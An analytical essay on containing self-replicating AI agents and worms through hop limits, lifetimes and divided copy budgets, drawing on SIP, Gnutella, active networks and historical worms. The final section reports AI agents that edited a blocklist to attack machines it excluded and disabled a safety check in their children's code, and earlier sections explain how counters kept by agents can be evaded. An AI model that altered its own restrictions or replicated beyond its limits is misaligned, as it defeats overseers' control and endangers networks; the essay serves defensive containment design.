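For a replicating agent, it is hard to keep a count that both follows the lineage and is enforced from outside the agent. A count stored among the agent's files would follow the lineage, but it would be payload-enforced, so the agent could choose whether to honour it. Routers are outside the agent's control and could enforce a count, but they handle packets, and nothing in a packet's header identifies the lineage that sent it.

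Both conditions are easiest to meet when an agent delegates work to helpers on a single host, where a helper can start only through the program that keeps the count.

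## How much spread do a hop limit and a lifetime still allow?

In the best case for a hop limit, the count follows a lineage from machine to machine, and every copy lowers the count and stops copying when it reaches zero. Simple arithmetic then gives the number of agents the limit permits.

### Counting the tree

Let b be the number of children each agent makes and H the hop limit. The original makes b children, they make b² between them, and generation k has b^k members. Copying stops after generation H, so the total, including the original, is

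S = 1 + b + b² + … + b^H

Multiplying everything by b gives

bS = b + b² + … + b^(H+1)

Subtracting the first line from the second cancels all but two terms and leaves (b − 1)S = b^(H+1) − 1, so

S = (b^(H+1) − 1) / (b − 1)

If each agent has exactly one child, the formula would divide by zero, but the total is simply H + 1.

| Children per agent | H = 3 | H = 5 | H = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
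| 2 | 15 | 63 | 255 |
| 3 | 40 | 364 | 3,280 |
| 10 | 1,111 | 111,111 | 11,111,111 |

A designer who wants at most 1,000 agents can set the hop limit H as high as 8 if each agent makes two children, but only as high as 2 if each makes ten. If the designer sets H to 8 expecting two children per agent and each makes ten instead, there could be 111 million agents without any of them exceeding the hop limit.

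Most agents in a large lineage are in its last generation. If each agent has three children and the hop limit is 7, that generation has 2,187 of the 3,280 agents. Lowering the limit by one removes the last generation, which divides the total by roughly b, the number of children per agent.

### Phone calls that multiply

Engineers encountered this arithmetic in internet telephony. The Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) sets up calls by passing requests between servers called proxies. A proxy can "fork" a request, forwarding it to several destinations so that, for example, a desk phone and a mobile ring together. Each request has a hop limit called Max-Forwards, with a recommended starting value of 70.

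*Addressing an Amplification Vulnerability in Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Forking Proxies* (Sparks, Lawrence and colleagues, 2008) describes two proxies with two accounts each, where every account forwards its calls to both accounts on the other proxy. One request becomes two, then four, then eight, until Max-Forwards runs out. With b = 2 and H = 70, the formula gives 2^71 − 1 requests, about 2.4 billion trillion. Near the end, the two proxies would have to keep track of about 2^70 requests at once.

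Participants tried a version of this at a session where developers test their SIP products against each other, using more than two proxies, all capping Max-Forwards at 20. After a handful of messages, the proxies began flooding each other with traffic. Some rebooted under the load and then rejoined the attack. The experiment ran for several hours, and extrapolation suggested that it would have finished in just under ten days. Sparks and colleagues estimate that with a limit of 70, the counter would take 3 trillion years to end the traffic, though doubling ten days for each of the fifty extra hops gives closer to 30 trillion.

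They responded by requiring any proxy that forks a request to check that the request isn't looping. The recommended check looks for an earlier pass through the same proxy with the same routing information. In the example with two proxies, this reduces the total to 14 requests. But an attacker with more accounts can delay the first repeat. If ten accounts each forward to all ten, a request can visit them in any order before it repeats one. The proxies then forward 9,864,100 requests, even though all of them check for loops. With five accounts, they forward only 325. A hop limit of 70 makes no difference here, because no path is longer than ten.

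The standard therefore added a limit on breadth called Max-Breadth, with a recommended value of 60. A proxy that forks a request with that value in two can give each branch 30. A branch with a value of 1 can still try several destinations, but only one after another. When a branch finishes, the proxy can reuse its share, so Max-Breadth limits how many branches are active at once but not the total number. Sparks and colleagues acknowledge that the attack would cause as much traffic as before, but over a longer period, giving operators a better chance to notice and intervene. An attacker can also send several requests, each with its own Max-Breadth of 60.

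A cap of 60 agents running at the same time would have the same weakness. It would limit the damage the lineage could do at any one moment, but the lineage could still go through thousands of copies as new ones replaced those that finished.

### Most networks are only a few hops across

The table assumes that every copy finds a new machine, but a real network is finite. Once the permitted tree is larger than the network, the hop limit only determines which machines stay out of reach. There are usually few of these, because each extra hop multiplies the number of machines within reach, which tends to keep paths short even in a large network.

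On the file-sharing network Gnutella, a computer sent each search to all its neighbours, which forwarded it to all of theirs, usually with a TTL of 7. Each computer kept a record of recent messages so that it didn't forward the same one again. *Mapping the Gnutella Network*, by Ripeanu, Foster and Iamnitchi, charted the connections with a program that requested a list of neighbours from each computer. The largest connected part of the network grew from 2,063 computers in November 2000 to 48,195 in May 2001, while the average stayed at 3.4 connections per computer. The two most distant computers were 12 hops apart, but more than 95% of pairs were at most seven hops apart, so a search with a TTL of 7 could reach nearly every computer.

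A search would reach far fewer computers if each had exactly the average of 3.4 connections. It would go to 3.4 neighbours, then to at most 2.4 new computers from each, and so on, for a total of about 1,100 after seven hops. The actual reach was probably larger because some computers had far more connections than others, and a message that reaches one of these hubs spreads widely in a single step. An agent that takes over a well-connected server would have the same advantage.

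Almost every search crossed almost every connection, so the traffic was heavy. Ripeanu and colleagues estimated it at about one gigabit per second for a network of 50,000 computers, excluding file transfers. That was equal to roughly 1.7% of the traffic on the main US internet links in December 2000.

For a worm, the relevant connections are those from a replica to the machines it can contact and take over. In the Toronto experiments reported in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, every machine could reach every other directly. The original agent could in principle have copied itself to all of them, so a hop limit of 1 would have left the whole network exposed. The generation numbers in those runs show which copy reached a machine first, but they are a poor measure of the machine's distance from the original agent.

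A hop limit of 7 would not have prevented any copies in the 15 runs, because no lineage went past generation seven. In one run that the paper illustrates, the worm spread to 27 machines in five generations. A limit of 3 would have forbidden some copies, but the older replicas would have kept running and could have tried the same machines themselves, so the limit would probably have slowed the worm more than it reduced its final reach. Dividing the network into segments with restricted traffic between them, as the paper recommends, lengthens the paths and makes a hop limit more effective.

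### A fresh lifetime for every copy

A lifetime counter limits copying indirectly, by limiting the time available for it. Suppose each replica receives a fresh lifetime T and makes working copies at an average rate r. Over its life it makes

R = rT

copies on average. R is the reproduction number, as in the study of epidemics. The expected size of generation k is R^k. If R is below 1, the generations shrink and the expected total for the lineage is 1/(1 − R). If R is above 1, they tend to grow, and the lineage may continue indefinitely.

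Palisade's unattended chain of copies took about 54 minutes per hop. The table below rounds this to one copy every 50 minutes and assumes that copies appear at random times at that average rate and that targets never run out.

| Lifetime of each replica | R | Chance that the lineage dies out | Expected total, with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 0.5 | 100% | 2 |
| 45 minutes | 0.9 | 100% | 10 |
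| 50 minutes | 1 | 100% | no finite value |
| 60 minutes | 1.2 | 69% | no finite value |
| 100 minutes | 2 | 20% | no finite value |
| 150 minutes | 3 | 6% | no finite value |

The lineage is certain to die out only if R is at most 1, which means a lifetime of no more than 50 minutes. A lifetime of exactly 50 minutes leaves no margin, because the lineage dies out only when chance produces a generation without children, and some lineages become very large first. If copying always took exactly 50 minutes, each replica could finish one copy just before it stopped, and the chain would never end.

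The rate r counts only copies that work. If an attempt takes 50 minutes whether or not it succeeds, an agent with the 33% success rate of Palisade's smaller Qwen model makes one working copy every 150 minutes, so a lifetime of up to 150 minutes would keep R at or below 1. At the 81% success rate of Claude Opus 4.6, the maximum falls to about 62 minutes. A lifetime that contains this year's agents may therefore be too long for next year's. The maximum also depends on hardware. One copy would take at least 28 hours on the cheap Android TV boxes in Anthropic's tests, so a lifetime of a day would be short enough there. Self-replicating prompts spread so fast that any lifetime short enough to contain them would be too short for an agent to be useful.

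The copying rate r also changes within a single outbreak. The Toronto worm's numbers at first grew roughly linearly, and it took about five days to reach half the network, which is a little over three new copies a day for the whole lineage. At that rate, a single agent at the start would have made a copy about every seven hours, and each of sixteen agents later would have made one about every five days. With a lifetime of one day, R would have been about 3 at the start and 0.2 later.

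These are rough estimates, and the laboratory's hardware may have contributed to the pattern, since the GPUs could serve only about ten requests at a time for each run. The estimates still suggest that a designer should choose the lifetime to suit conditions at the beginning of an outbreak, when targets are plentiful, although nobody will have measured r by then.

Adding a hop limit guarantees that the lineage ends even when R is above 1. If every replica lives for at most T and there are at most H generations after the original, the last replica stops no later than (H + 1)T after the start. With a lifetime of 100 minutes and a hop limit of 7, the lineage ends within 13 hours and 20 minutes, and the expected total is at most 255 agents. With a lifetime of one day and the same hop limit, it ends within eight days, but R rises to 28.8 and the expected total could reach about 17 billion if there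 were enough machines.

### One deadline for the whole lineage

The alternative is a deadline that all copies inherit, which ends the lineage whatever the value of R. The faster the agents copy themselves, the larger the lineage grows before the deadline.

Suppose each agent makes one copy exactly every 50 minutes. The lineage doubles with each round of copying, so it has 2^n members after n rounds. A hop limit of H reduces this number by stopping copying at generation H. Each member of generation k corresponds to one way of choosing, from the n rounds, the k rounds of copying that led from the first agent to it. Generation k therefore has "n choose k" members, and the total under the hop limit is the sum of these numbers from generation 0 to generation H.

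| Shared deadline | Completed rounds | No hop limit | H = 7 | H = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 4 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| 8 hours | 9 | 512 | 502 | 130 |
| 12 hours | 14 | 16,384 | 9,908 | 470 |
| 24 hours | 28 | 268,435,456 | 1,683,218 | 3,683 |

The figure of 16,384 for twelve hours is close to the 13,000 replicas in Palisade's simulator. The simulator also assumes an unlimited supply of targets, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

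A hop limit of 7 has almost no effect for the first eight hours, and after twelve it has prevented only about 40% of the copies. The original and its early children keep copying throughout, so the lineage gains many agents at low hop counts before it reaches the limit. A short deadline for the whole lineage is much more effective. A four-hour deadline allows 16 agents, even without a hop limit. If each replica instead gets a fresh four-hour lifetime, it has nearly five children on average, and the lineage can continue indefinitely.

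### Removal from outside

A lineage can also lose members when someone finds them and shuts them down. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study agents that would earn money, pay for their own computing and copy themselves between cloud providers without a human sponsor. They argue that such a lineage can persist if it creates new copies faster than existing ones are shut down.

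The number of replicas grows when they copy themselves faster than they are taken down, which is the same condition as R > 1. If each replica makes copies at rate r and outsiders remove it after an average time M, it makes an average of rM copies first. That number is greater than 1 exactly when r is greater than 1/M, the takedown rate per replica. A lifetime counter in effect takes each replica down on schedule, without anyone having to find it. Without a counter, M may be very long. A typical company needs ten days to detect an intruder, and a replica that copies itself every 50 minutes would make 288 copies in that time.

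Expiry and removal by outsiders can work together. Suppose outsiders remove replicas at random moments, after 100 minutes on average. That alone leaves R at 2. Adding a lifetime of 69 minutes would bring R down to 1, while a lifetime limit alone would have to be 50 minutes. Detection has to be about as fast as copying before it allows a much longer lifetime.

Qu and colleagues don't specify whether their rates apply to each replica or to the whole lineage, which matters when defenders have limited capacity. A team that can remove 100 copies a day falls behind once there are four replicas, because together they make about 115 a day. The lineage then grows, and the team removes a smaller share of it each day. The Toronto worm's surviving replicas could also take over a repaired machine again, so removing a copy without fixing the weakness may achieve little.

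Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee that a lineage will survive, because a small one can die out by chance. If removals and copies happen at random, a lineage that starts with one agent and spawns at twice the takedown rate still dies out half the time. This makes early removal valuable. Shutting down the only replica ends the lineage, but Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that shutting down one infected computer is not enough once working copies exist elsewhere.

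### What tighter limits cost

Tightening any of these limits also restricts legitimate agents. An agent with a lifetime of less than 50 minutes cannot finish a longer job unless it can hand the work to a successor, which is itself a copy. A shared deadline of four hours keeps the lineage small but rules out day-long tasks.

A less restrictive rule limits the time during which an agent may copy itself but lets it keep working afterwards. R depends only on how many copies an agent makes, so a replica that may copy for 40 minutes and then run for a week has an R of 0.8 at the pace assumed above. Agents that discover late in a task that they need help can no longer copy themselves to get it. The rule also lets every replica act for the whole week, so it suits a designer who worries more about growth than about what each agent does.

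Agents that delegate are a harder case, because they are meant to create several helpers. Keeping R below 1 would mean that agents create fewer than one helper each on average, which rules out most useful teams. A hop limit fits this case better, since a limit of three hops allows a team of 40 if each agent creates three helpers. But it allows all 40 even if the job needs fewer, and it would stop a job that needs a fourth level of delegation even if the whole team were only five agents.

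Sparks and colleagues faced the same choice with SIP. They considered a lower cap on Max-Forwards, which would have cut the attack exponentially but also limited how far ordinary requests could travel, perhaps enough to break existing systems. Banning forks altogether seemed too extreme to them. They also considered never returning the breadth of finished branches, so that a request starting with a breadth of 60 could cause at most 60 transactions. This would have limited every version of the attack, including the one with ten accounts, but they rejected it too because they expected it to break existing deployments. Designers of agent systems have fewer old deployments to protect, so a total that nobody can replenish may be worth the disruption for them.

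## Can one budget cover a whole family of copies?

A cap on the total number of copies normally requires someone to keep count for the whole lineage. Dividing a budget among the agents avoids this. The original agent starts with a fixed number of units, each copy uses one up, and a parent must supply its children's units from its own share. An agent then has to check only its own share before copying itself, and the total number of copies still can't exceed the starting number of units.

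### Sixteen units, divided or copied

Suppose an original agent, O, has 16 units. To make a child, it must hand over at least one unit, and the copying uses up one of those units. If O gives 8 units to each of two children, it has none left and each child starts with 7. Each child then gives 4 units to one child and 3 to another, and these grandchildren start with 3 and 2. The lineage continues like this until the units are gone.

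If O starts with a copied counter of 16, each of its children starts with 15, no matter how many it has, and each of their children starts with 14. The table shows how many replicas each rule allows if every agent has two children whenever its count permits.

| Generation | Copied counter of 16 | Divided budget of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 0 |
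| 6 to 15 | 65,472 | 0 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 0 |
| All replicas | 131,070 | 16 |

With ten children per agent, the copied counter would allow about 11 quadrillion replicas, while the divided budget would still allow 16. O could use all its units to make 16 children that can't copy themselves. It could also make one child and give it the remaining units, and if each descendant did the same, the result would be a chain of 16 replicas.

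The general claim is that an agent with n units has at most n descendants. The proof is by induction, working up the family tree from agents that have no units. Such an agent can't make copies, so the claim holds for n = 0. Now take an agent with n units, where n is at least 1, and assume the claim holds for every smaller number. The agent gives its k children g₁, g₂, …, gₖ units. Each of these numbers is at least 1, and the agent can't give away more than it has, so

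g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ ≤ n

The first child starts with g₁ − 1 units, because copying used one. That is fewer than n, so by assumption this child has at most g₁ − 1 descendants. Counting the child itself, its branch contains at most g₁ replicas. The same reasoning applies to the other branches, so all the branches together contain at most g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ replicas, which is no more than n.

The proof holds regardless of the order in which agents copy themselves or how long they run, provided that each copy uses up at least one unit and no unit is ever in two places at once. Most of the practical problems with divided budgets come from the second condition.

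*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version for teams of agents that write software. Their budgets have six parts, including tokens (the units of text that models process), calls and seconds. For each part, an agent's own use plus what it gives its children must fit within its budget. The same kind of induction then shows that the whole team stays within the original budget. A program can check the planned shares before any model runs. In one example, a coordinating agent with 100 calls gives 50 to a researcher, 15 to a coder and 35 to a tester, which leaves none for itself. The proof assumes that every tool uses a fixed amount of the budget. If the amounts vary at random, the guarantee holds only on average.

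Talluri and colleagues divide seconds the same way they divide calls. The three helpers get 120, 30 and 60 seconds, which count as 210 even if they work in parallel and finish within 120. That is sensible for budgeting computing time, but a deadline doesn't have to be divided. All the children can inherit "stop at noon", because one agent running until noon doesn't use up the others' time.

Dividing a budget makes it less flexible, because O has to set the shares before it's clear which branch will need more. If one branch starts with 7 units and makes only two copies, 5 units go unused while another branch may have run out. A designer can let children return unused units, but returns can introduce new counting errors once the agents are on different machines.

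### Packets that carried programs

In the late 1990s, network researchers built a divided budget for active networks, in which packets carried small programs that routers ran. A program could control where its packet went next and send new packets with their own programs. A faulty program could therefore multiply its traffic as well as send it in circles.

*PLAN* (Hicks, Kakkar and colleagues, 1998) presented a language for such programs. *The resource bound*, a chapter of the language's documentation, explains how PLAN limited them. Every packet has a number called its resource bound, which falls by one at each hop. When a program sends a new packet, it chooses how much of its own bound to transfer to that packet. A packet whose bound reaches zero can't travel any further or send anything. The network enforces the limit, because a program can't change its bound directly. It can only ask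 the machine it is running on for the current value and specify how much a new packet should get.

The chapter's example is a program written to shuttle between two hosts forever, each time giving its entire remaining bound to the next packet. PLAN deducts one unit per hop, so if the program starts with 60 units and the hosts are five hops apart, it makes 12 crossings and stops. A program that sent two packets each time would have to split its remaining units between them, so all its packets together could still travel at most 60 hops. Similarly, 16 units are enough for 16 new packets only if each goes no further than a neighbour.

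ANTS, another active network system, used a different rule. Wetherall (1999) explains in *Active network vision and reality* that ANTS nodes controlled the TTL and required every new packet to have a smaller one than its parent. According to the documentation for a later version, *ANTS v2.0 API*, a child gets the parent's TTL minus one and the parent also loses one, which is not "zero-sum". A packet with a TTL of 16 that makes one child leaves two packets with 15 each. If both do the same, there are four with 14, and so on up to 65,536 packets. ANTS restricted breadth more than a plain hop limit, which wouldn't lower the parent's TTL, but the total could still grow exponentially.

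Wetherall acknowledged that PLAN went further, because a packet's original TTL bounded everything that it and its descendants could use, but he still considered this insufficient. Multicast, which delivers one message to a whole group, legitimately needs more hops for a larger group, so a budget that allows it is far too generous for most other programs. A TTL also doesn't restrict where the activity happens, so a program could use up its whole count bouncing between two neighbouring machines. As a stopgap, ANTS required a trusted authority to approve and sign each program before nodes would run it freely. In their 2002 review of both systems, *Experiences with Capsule-based Active Networking*, Hicks, Moore and colleagues still listed some denial-of-service problems as unsolved.

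Both of Wetherall's objections also apply to AI agents. A budget that lets a research agent start 200 helpers would also let it start 200 replicas, all of which could attack the same company.

### Why the idea came back

Each call an agent makes to a model usually costs money, and a loop of failed attempts can cost thousands of dollars before anyone notices. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets between 2023 and 2026, across 21 frameworks (software for building and running agents). Each case is backed by a public GitHub issue report. The paper also lists 28 gaps in budget controls that maintainers had acknowledged and 14 requests for controls that didn't exist.

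The catalogue shows that the same kind of failure recurs in separately developed projects, but it can't show how common the failure is, and Khan declines to estimate it. Khan looked for overruns and did not count the agents that stayed within budget. Public reports also leave out closed platforms, and a framework with many reports may just have many users. The causes are less certain than the incidents. Two people classified the cases independently, and they agreed well on which were confirmed incidents but only moderately on which of eight mechanisms caused each one.

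Khan counts 11 incidents involving one of these mechanisms, which effectively lets more than one agent spend the same unit of budget. Suppose a parent with $10 left starts three helpers at once. Each helper reads the balance, finds $10 and starts a job costing $6. Together they spend $18, which is $8 more than the parent had.

Khan's remedy, written in the programming language Rust, is a budget that a program can move but not duplicate. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a working program, tracks which part of the code owns each value. It rejects code that gives a budget to a helper and then uses that budget again. In Khan's experiments, the faulty pattern overspent in all 30 runs in Python, which lacks this check. But a Python counter with a proper lock, which lets only one helper at a time change the balance, overspent in none, so the advantage of the Rust version is that a programmer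 can't forget the lock.

This protection requires the software to reserve money before each call, when the exact cost is still unknown. Khan's default method reserves four to six times what calls actually cost, which makes much of the budget unavailable while they run. A more exact method reserves close to the true cost but adds roughly one to two seconds per call. The reservation can be too small for models that reason at length before answering, because the provider may charge for hidden text that the output limit doesn't cover.

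*Agent Contracts* (2026) applies the divided rule to a team of agents by requiring the children's budgets to add up to no more than the parent's. In its test, a researcher, an analyst and a reporter worked through 50 topics, and their budgets always met this requirement. In one run, however, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system stopped it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, point out that the system checks token use between actions, so a single call can exceed the budget before its token use is known. The test therefore shows that the system divided the budget correctly, but not that the agents stayed within their shares. If every agent can exceed its share by one large call, the total overshoot can grow with the size of the team.

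Copies are easier to budget than tokens in this respect. Each copy always uses one unit of the budget, so the machine that keeps the count can block a copy before it starts.

### Nesting caps in current systems

Other agent systems cap only how deeply agents may delegate. *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, for example, sets a default limit of three levels. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol for agents that spend a person's money, which allows at most five levels and limits spending separately.

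A nesting cap is a copied counter. It is popular with designers because a new helper's depth is its parent's plus one, so nobody has to record how many siblings it has. The cap is enough to stop runaway delegation, but if each agent can create ten helpers, five levels still allow over 100,000 of them, while a divided budget of five allows only five.

A limit on money can have the same flaw. Zhu and Wang discuss AIP, a protocol in which agents pass on authority through signed digital permits, called tokens. Each permit has a spending ceiling that can't be higher than its parent's. The ceiling applies to each permit separately and isn't a running balance, so an agent with a $100 ceiling could issue ten permits for $90 each. All ten would be valid, and together they would authorise $900 unless another system tracked the total.

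### When a reply gets lost

On one computer, a lock or a compiler can keep a unit from being in two places. This is much harder when agents run on different machines, because messages can arrive late or not at all. Zhu and Wang give the example of a grant of two payments, divided equally between workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request but gets no reply. After a while, the program that manages A assumes the request has failed and refunds A's unit, which B then spends. But A's request was only slow, and its payment now goes through as a third. The table compares this sequence with one in which nobody refunds the unit.

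| Event | Payments made, with refund | Units free, with refund | Payments made, no refund | Units free, no refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B receive one unit each | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B pays | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A requests a payment and the reply gets lost | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The waiting time runs out | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B tries to pay again | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A's payment goes through | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

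No step in the faulty sequence breaks the rule on dividing the budget, and the shares never add up to more than two. The agents still make three payments because silence is mistakenly treated as evidence that nothing happened.

Replication is especially prone to this mistake because it is slow. Each hop took about 54 minutes in the unattended chain that Air and colleagues ran. If a system refunded a unit whenever a copy failed to report within 30 minutes, a parent would get its unit back while the copying was still going on and could use it to start another copy. If every copy took longer than 30 minutes, every unit would be refunded and the lineage could grow without limit.

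Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep a unit charged while the outcome is uncertain. Before an agent's request goes out, the system reserves the request's maximum possible cost and gives it a fixed identifying key. The request must pass through a gateway, a machine that checks the reservation and makes the payment. A trustworthy receipt turns the reservation into a final charge, and the key keeps a repeated receipt from counting twice. The unit becomes available again only with authoritative proof that the payment didn't happen and can't happen later. Without a receipt or such proof, the system can write the unit off but never reuse it. At every moment, the units that are available, in transit, reserved, awaiting an outcome, spent or written off must add up to the number originally issued.

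The drawback is that agents may be unable to use everything they were entitled to. If A's payment failed but nobody can prove it, the user gets only one of the two payments they authorised. The loss could be larger for replicas, because each child takes its whole share of the budget with it. If a parent gives 8 units to a copy and loses contact, all 8 are unusable until someone establishes what happened. Giving each new copy a single unit at first would limit the loss. Even then, if nobody could prove which attempts had failed, 16 units would yield only about five working replicas at the 33% success rate of the smaller Qwen model in Palisade's main experiment.

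A second drawback arises when a network splits and groups of agents lose contact with each other. Suppose two groups share one unassigned unit. The first group can't tell whether the second has already spent it, so if both may spend it without asking, they can spend it twice. Zhu and Wang conclude that the system must assign the unit to one group beforehand or make both wait until they can coordinate. Dividing the budget in advance lets every group continue with its own share, but a group that runs out can't borrow from one it can't reach.

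A helper with more than one parent can also count the same budget twice. Suppose two agents send work to the same reviewer, and each attaches a reference to the same 5 units. If the reviewer adds the two amounts, it has 10 units to spend instead of 5. The proof for the family tree doesn't cover this case because it assumes that each agent has one parent. Zhu and Wang handle it by tracking where each unit came from, so that the reviewer can combine only units that are separate.

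Zhu and Wang proved that the system stays within its budget despite crashes, lost messages and split networks, and they tested small versions of it. One test exhaustively checked a limited model of the design, and another ran two processes and crashed them at chosen moments. The budget held in every case tested, and the tests caught a deliberately faulty version that refunded units after a timeout. They didn't test the system with AI models or in a working business. The result also depends on the gateway, the stored records and the other machines that enforce the budget being trustworthy, and they don't claim it holds if an attacker controls that infrastructure.

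### Copies that bypass the accounts

A divided budget limits only the spending that passes through whoever keeps the accounts. Wang states this condition for AESP, in which an agent needs a digital signature to spend money. If a compromised agent can reach the signing software by bypassing the software that checks its requests, the protocol's guarantee no longer holds.

A company that rents servers or sells access to a model could track the budget of an agent that uses its service, but no such company is involved when an agent copies an open-weight model to a machine it has broken into. The agent can transfer the file without a permit from a gateway, and the new copy can start without any units.

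Storing the budget among the agent's own files wouldn't solve this, because copying a file leaves the original in place. If O has a recorded budget of 16 units and copies its whole directory to another machine, both records will show 16 unless someone subtracts from them. An administrator could cause the same problem without any bad intent by restoring an agent from a backup made before it spent its units. Khan's compiler stops a program from duplicating a budget within its own code, but it can't stop someone from copying the machine's disk.

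## What happens when the agent keeps its own count?

A count stored among an agent's files can fail if someone copies the files or if the agent edits them. Earlier worms that limited their own spread couldn't make such edits because they were fixed programs, though several of their limits failed for other reasons. In recent experiments, AI agents sometimes altered restrictions in their own code without being asked.

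### Three premises

Suppose an agent's task is to install copies of itself on more machines, and the hop counter in its files has reached zero. The argument against letting the agent keep this count has three premises:

1. Write access: the agent can write to the memory that holds the counter.
2. Obstruction: the counter sometimes blocks the agent's task.
3. Diagnosis: the agent can find the cause of a failure and change it.

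If all three are true, the agent can remove the counter, and its task gives it a reason to. It might still leave the counter alone if it prioritizes the limit over the task, but training would have to instill that priority.

| | Fixed program | Agent | Self-replicating prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write access | Yes, but its code makes no use of it | Usually | The model relaying the text writes the next copy's number |
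| Obstruction | Yes, at the limit | Yes, if the task needs more copies or time | Not for the relaying model, which has other work |
| Diagnosis | No | Yes, if it is capable enough | The relaying model may be able to, but has little reason to |

A fixed program can overwrite the memory that holds its counter, but only if its author wrote an instruction to do so. When the counter reaches zero, the program can't investigate why its copying has stopped.

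An agent can investigate how its count is stored, and it is hard to deny write access to an agent that copies itself, because copying a program means writing its files. Even if an administrator locks the agent's own files, the agent could write a higher number of remaining hops into its child's files. The child's number is out of the agent's reach only if a program that the agent doesn't control makes the copy.

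A self-replicating prompt might keep its count in a line reading "copy 3 of 5", with a request to raise the first number each time. The model that relays the text could write any number, but it is more likely to copy the count wrongly than to tamper with it, because its own task, such as handling someone's e-mail, doesn't depend on the text spreading.

### Worms that limited themselves

*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes worms that researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center built to do useful work on idle computers, such as testing the network. Each worm consisted of segments on different computers, and in the simplest design every segment carried the total number of computers the worm should occupy. The segments sent each other regular reports. If one stopped reporting, the others found another idle computer and copied the program there.

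One night the researchers left a small worm running, and by morning it had crashed about 100 computers. Shoch and Hupp suspect that a copy was corrupted on the way to a new machine, so that each computer it reached loaded the program and crashed. The worm counted only working segments towards its intended size, so it was always short of segments and kept looking for more.

A worm could also outgrow its limit without any corruption. If a network fault separated the halves of a two-segment worm, each segment treated the other as dead and replaced it. Once the connection returned, there were two worms with two segments each, both the right size by their own count.

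The researchers stopped the runaway worm by sending a special packet that made every segment quit. This limit was also self-kept, because it depended on the segments still containing the code to respond to the packet. Later the researchers added a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network and could shrink or shut down a worm that grew too large. After the initial test period, their worms ran without trouble, one for more than a month.

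One test worm also had a lifetime counter. Each segment expired after a random interval and released its computer. The remaining segments then replaced the expired segment as they would any other lost one, so the worm kept running. The researchers did this deliberately to test the replacement procedure.

The Morris worm, which Robert Morris of Cornell released in November 1988, had a limit on how many copies could run on one computer. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, analysed reconstructions of its code. A new copy looked for another copy on the same machine, and if it found one, the two exchanged random numbers to decide which should quit. But one copy in seven skipped this check and became what Spafford calls "immortal". A copy also became immortal if it encountered an error during the exchange.

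Suppose 70 copies reach one computer. About ten skip the check and stay. The other 60 eliminate each other until one is left, so the computer ends up with about 11 copies instead of one. The number keeps rising as more copies arrive.

Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* gives other reasons why the limit failed. A new copy tried to infect at least one other computer before it checked for other copies, and a copy that lost the draw kept working for several more rounds before it quit. New copies also lacked their parents' records of infected computers, so they kept trying to reinfect those machines. The University of Utah computer science department's main computer was infected at 8:49 pm. By 10:06 pm it had reached its maximum of 100 active processes and was unusable.

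Spafford guessed that the one-in-seven exception was meant to stop administrators from killing the worm with a fake copy. eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* reports from court documents that Morris did fear such a trick. Morris therefore weakened the limit on purpose. (In eWeek's account, the worm checked whether a computer was already infected and ignored every seventh "yes". In the code that Spafford and Seeley analysed, the new copy was already running when it checked.) A limit that responds to outside signals gives defenders a way to stop a worm, as the stop packet did at Xerox, so anyone who wants a worm to survive has a reason to make exceptions.

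The worm also avoided a count that its hosts kept. Unix gave lower priority to processes that had been running for a long time. The worm regularly started a new process and ended the old one, which restored its normal priority. The count was outside the worm's control, but it applied to a single process, and the worm continued in the next one.

Code Red, a worm that spread in 2001, used the date as its limit. According to CAIDA, a research centre that measures internet traffic, the worm stopped infecting other computers on the 20th of every month and attacked the White House's website until the 28th. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002) found that on 19 July, the day before the stop, the worm infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. The limit then seems to have mostly worked. Langdon (2001), a systems administrator in Australia, told a security mailing list that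 suspicious traffic had suddenly fallen to its earlier level as the date changed in universal time.

A calendar stop gives every copy the same deadline, so a child doesn't get extra days. Code Red's stop came only after the worm had reached hundreds of thousands of computers, and it ended the copying but not the harm, because the infected machines then began the attack. It also depended on each computer's clock. If one clock in 10,000 had been wrong, about 36 of the 359,000 computers could have continued to spread the worm after the 20th. The stop was also temporary. Infections could resume on 1 August, and that day claffy (2001) reported in *Code Red growth stats* that the number of active infected hosts had been growing exponentially.

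Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, had two limits. Each infected USB stick could infect at most three computers, and the worm was due to stop spreading in June 2012. If people plugged two clean sticks into every infected computer, each computer could lead to six more infections, and the worm could grow indefinitely without any stick exceeding its own limit. Stuxnet did spread far beyond its target. The end date, like Code Red's, relied on each computer's clock. Security companies had known about the worm for two years by that date, so there was probably much less spreading left to stop.

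None of these worms removed its own limit. The limits failed mostly because of what they counted and the exceptions their programmers allowed. An agent's counter can fail in the same ways even if the agent never changes it.

### Agents that changed their own restrictions

The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* spread through a test network of 33 virtual machines. It had restrictions in its own code as well as containment outside it. The restrictions included a blocklist of addresses the agents were not to attack, such as machines the researchers might use for monitoring, and a check that each copy was inside a virtual machine before it started work.

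In the experiments, agents sometimes found the blocklist and changed it so that it no longer covered the machine they planned to attack. They did this before the list had stopped them. A bug also made the environment check fail on two operating systems, even for copies inside the test network. Several times, a parent whose child had failed to start traced the problem to this check, disabled it in the child's code and started the child successfully.

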